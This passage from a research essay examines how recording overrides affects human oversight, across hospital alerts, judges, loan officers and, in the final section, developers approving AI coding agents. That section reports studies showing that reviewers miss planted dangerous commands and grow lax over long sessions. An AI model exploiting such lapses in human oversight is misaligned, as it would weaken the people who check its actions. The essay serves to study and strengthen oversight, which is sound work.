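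One of the eleven alerts prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. A panel of clinicians and technical staff blamed its design because the alert reacted to a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for the admission. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technicians found no fault in its logic, and interviews with staff linked the rise partly to the end of universal masking. This kind of analysis needs the site, the department and the job of the person who overrode the alert, but not their name.

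Recording the reasons for overrides can add detail that a count leaves out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, and the reason they gave most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, or that the decision belonged to another physician. Each of these reasons calls for a different change to the alert.

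Records that link decisions to people can also expose discrimination, or a prescriber who dismisses every warning. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which an algorithm's advice had a racially unequal effect on high-risk defendants. A court can look for the same pattern only if it stores both the recommendation and the judge's decision. The review also describes researchers who added details such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances to a model of judges' decisions. The model then predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately, which suggests that the better judges were using those details well. A note written at the time of the decision may also be a loan officer's best defence if the borrower defaults.

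### Changing the record

The threshold model gives a rough idea of how each change to a record should affect overriding. Suppose a worker cares only about blame and effort. A wrong override brings 20 units of blame, wrongly accepting the system's output brings 10, and overriding takes 1 extra unit of effort. The worker then overrides when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 0.70.

| Change | What it alters | New threshold |
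|---|---|---|
| Log acceptances too, and review some of them | Blame for wrongly accepting rises from 10 to 20 | 0.525 |
| Ask for reasons on the same share of overrides and acceptances | Extra effort of overriding falls from 1 to 0 | 0.67 |
| Let urgent overrides go first and ask for the explanation later | Effort at the moment of decision falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Keep records of overrides out of discipline | Blame for wrongly overriding falls from 20 to 10 | 0.55 |
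| Keep records of overrides and acceptances out of discipline | Both kinds of blame halve, to 10 and 5 | 0.73 |
| Drop a target for fewer overrides | Removes pressure that had raised the effort term to 5 | 0.70, down from 0.83 |

Logging acceptances takes little effort, and many systems already do it. But it makes wrongly accepting a recommendation riskier only if somebody reads the entries, and it could make people too reluctant to accept. In Almog's study, freelancers took the AI's advice less, and did worse, when an evaluator could see how often they took it. An employer who ranks staff by how often they agree with the software could therefore replace a bias toward accepting with a bias toward overriding. No experiment has compared recording only overrides with recording both overrides and acceptances.

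Reviewing acceptances is the only way to find missed overrides, and it takes time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking people's understanding of research done by AI, gives sample sizes that also apply here. If 5% of cases are bad, a random sample of 14 has a 50% chance of including at least one, a sample of 45 has a 90% chance, and a sample of 90 has a 99% chance. Measuring a change takes much larger samples. To detect a rise in missed overrides from 1% to 3% of acceptances, reviewers would need to read about 770 acceptances from before the change and 770 from after it.

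*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that such audits take up analyst time that the automation was supposed to free. The EDPS adds that reviewing a sample catches mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that mistakes in cases outside the sample may go uncorrected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The main reason to ask for explanations on only a sample of decisions is that asking every time has worked badly. Alsaidan and colleagues found that in Riyadh, where the menu appeared at every override, most of the typed reasons were meaningless. A doctor who has to explain one decision in ten, whether or not she agreed with the software, might write something useful. Most justified overrides would then have no explanation on file, so the software should let anyone add a note. Nobody seems to have tested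 this arrangement.

Letting people make urgent overrides before recording them would have avoided the treatment delays that the nearly hard stop caused for four patients at Penn. Pilots already do this in an emergency. But people may start to treat ordinary cases as urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, reports that nurses often use the override, which skips the pharmacist's check, when there is no emergency. Possible causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the rules allow. One suggestion is to grant access according to the clinical reason for needing the drug.

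The best evidence for keeping records out of discipline comes from air traffic control, where confidential reports revealed many events that managers hadn't known about, but this evidence concerns reporting, not overriding. In the table, protecting overrides and acceptances equally reduces the blame for both, leaves the imbalance between them, and makes the effort of overriding count for more. A worker who cares only about blame would then override slightly less. For one who also gives the outcome a weight of 100, the threshold would fall slightly, from 0.53 to 0.52. Protection therefore works best when overrides and acceptances are also recorded equally and take equal effort.

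Dropping targets is the easiest change. The allegations about naviHealth and the history of Robodebt both suggest that targets can make staff ignore what they know, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

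Managers can still use the override rate as a warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing it with the system's measured error rate, reasonably arguing that someone who never overrides a system with known errors isn't really reviewing it. But a reviewer could match a 5% error rate by overriding the wrong 5% of cases.

### Protecting staff and holding them to account

If a hospital promises never to act on its override log, it can't use the log to stop a nurse who dismisses every sepsis warning without looking at the patient. Patients have a strong claim to know that someone will stop her. But without such a promise, a careful nurse may follow a warning she thinks is wrong because she fears the override will be held against her.

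Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible. If that is right, a hospital can't get effective oversight from people who bear no responsibility for it. But the argument limits whom the hospital can fairly blame, because a nurse who had no time to examine the patient, or no authority to dismiss the warning, wasn't fully responsible.

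*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers organisations a template that includes recording the rationale for decisions so that auditors can hold people to account. It also lists willingness to intervene among the things an overseer needs, and such recording could weaken that willingness. But the framework treats correcting individual outputs, redesigning the system, and enforcing rules as separate jobs. A hospital could therefore give the people who redesign alerts a record of every override with names removed, and let managers see names only under published exceptions, such as when someone repeatedly dismisses alerts without opening the chart.

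A reviewer judging an individual override should see what the nurse saw, but should not learn at first what happened to the patient. This would make it easier to excuse a justified override that turned out badly. But it would take a second clinician's time, colleagues on a small ward might guess who was involved, and a court might still obtain the record. These proposals are reasonable, but no study has shown that they make people more willing to override.

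### Planting errors and varying the rule

To measure deterrence, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong, and the surest way is to plant wrong ones. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting bad outputs among the requests that people approve for AI systems, and replaying past near misses.

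A planted error has to be harmless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if a failed check can alter the live system. A hospital should normally use simulated patients or old cases, because a planted overdose on a real ward could reach a patient. The people being tested must also be able to detect the error from the information available to them. Otherwise, they would have no good reason to override it.

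A bank could then randomly assign its loan officers to three groups. In the first, the system stores an officer's name only when the officer overrides it. In the second, it stores the name with every decision, and in the third it never stores the name. The bank truthfully tells each group what is stored, and nobody has to enter a reason, so the effort is the same for all. If the first group rejects fewer of the planted errors than the third, the record deters justified overrides. If the second group rejects more of them than the first, it helps to record acceptances as well as overrides.

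Researchers should count overrides of correct recommendations separately and ask officers what they thought would happen to the record. They should also not show managers each officer's score on the planted errors. If managers could see the scores, officers in every group would have a new reason to fear accepting a wrong recommendation, which could hide the effect of the override record.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would also help to separate deterrence from automation bias. Suppose officers in all three groups privately judge the same loans to be sound, but those in the first group more often go along with the software's refusal. Some might have honestly changed their minds, but that should happen about equally often in every group, so the extra agreement in the first group would come from officers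 who noticed the problem and held back.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) compares several ways to randomise such trials and considers how effects change with repeated use. Switching the same officers between rules requires fewer people, but habits from the first rule may persist under the second. Switching the rule from one loan to the next is riskier, since an officer who is sometimes watched may act as if always watched. A bank that plans to introduce the rule everywhere could start it at different branches in a random order. Any of these trials should run for months, because officers may forget about the record or hear of a colleague who got into trouble over it.

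### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose officers override 80% of wrong recommendations without the record, and the bank wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

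The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 5% of ordinary recommendations are wrong, the bank needs about 5,800 decisions in each group to get 290 wrong ones. Someone also has to identify the wrong recommendations without knowing what the officer decided. Planting enough errors to raise the share to 10% would halve the number of decisions needed, but officers who meet too many errors may stop trusting the software.

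Each group would also include about 5,500 correct recommendations, enough to detect a fall in needless overrides from 6.3% to 5%. A trial of this size could therefore show whether recording deters mostly needless overrides or also deters justified ones.

The calculation assumes every decision is independent. Officers at the same branch share a manager and customs, so researchers learn less from 30 decisions at one branch than from 30 decisions at 30 branches. If the bank assigns whole branches to a rule, it has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per branch and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between branches. With m at 30 and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. The bank then needs about 710 wrong recommendations in each group, which takes 24 branches and about 14,200 ordinary decisions. Assigning individual officers takes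 fewer decisions, but colleagues under different rules may influence one another. Decisions by the same officer also tend to be alike, so they need a similar correction.

### People who approve or interrupt AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing software and running it. A coding agent may stop and ask its user for permission to run a command. The user overrides the agent by refusing permission or by interrupting it while it works.

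How often people override a coding agent depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject only 3% of requests for a single action, but 39% of plans. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted or corrected the agent on 50.2% of their prompts. These figures are compatible because one prompt can lead to many requests, and most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn.

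Experienced users also oversee agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some people evidently stop checking each step and watch for problems instead, but others may not watch much at all. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

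A low rejection rate could mean that most requests are safe, so Anthropic tested people with a planted error. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

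The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers and the software each refused. Still, good judgement doesn't easily explain the steep fall over a session, since the later commands were just as dangerous.

Reviews of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues think declining effort better explains the fall in comments. They suggest flagging reviewers who approve many changes in a row. This would single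 out approvals for recording instead of overrides, and reviewers could avoid the flag by occasionally rejecting a sound change.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not be as careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was too small to confirm with this survey. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many teams would have trouble identifying mistaken approvals afterwards.

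People can also feel careful while missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but often missed those that didn't, while remaining confident.

When requests are many and fast, even a small effort on each one adds up. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take more than half an hour. A request may also lack the information needed to judge it, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). In those conditions, people approve bad requests mostly because they don't notice them, so fear of a record has little effect. But a log that stores a developer's name beside every approval makes it easy to blame the developer for missing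 a bad request after reviewing dozens of others.

Asking people about fewer, larger decisions makes more sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and limiting how many requests each reviewer receives. The software can automatically log the agent's actions and what the person saw, and ask for a reason only occasionally. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a record that also distinguishes rewording an agent's work from replacing its decision, and only replacing the decision suggests that the agent decided wrongly.

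None of these studies varied whether the system recorded approvals or refusals, so they can't show whether a record deters people from stopping an agent. A new study could adapt Anthropic's method to test this, but with one planted command per person, it would need about 1,260 people in each group to detect a fall in refusals from 13.6% to 10%. Planting several commands per session would reduce that number, although a tester who spots the first will probably look harder for the next.
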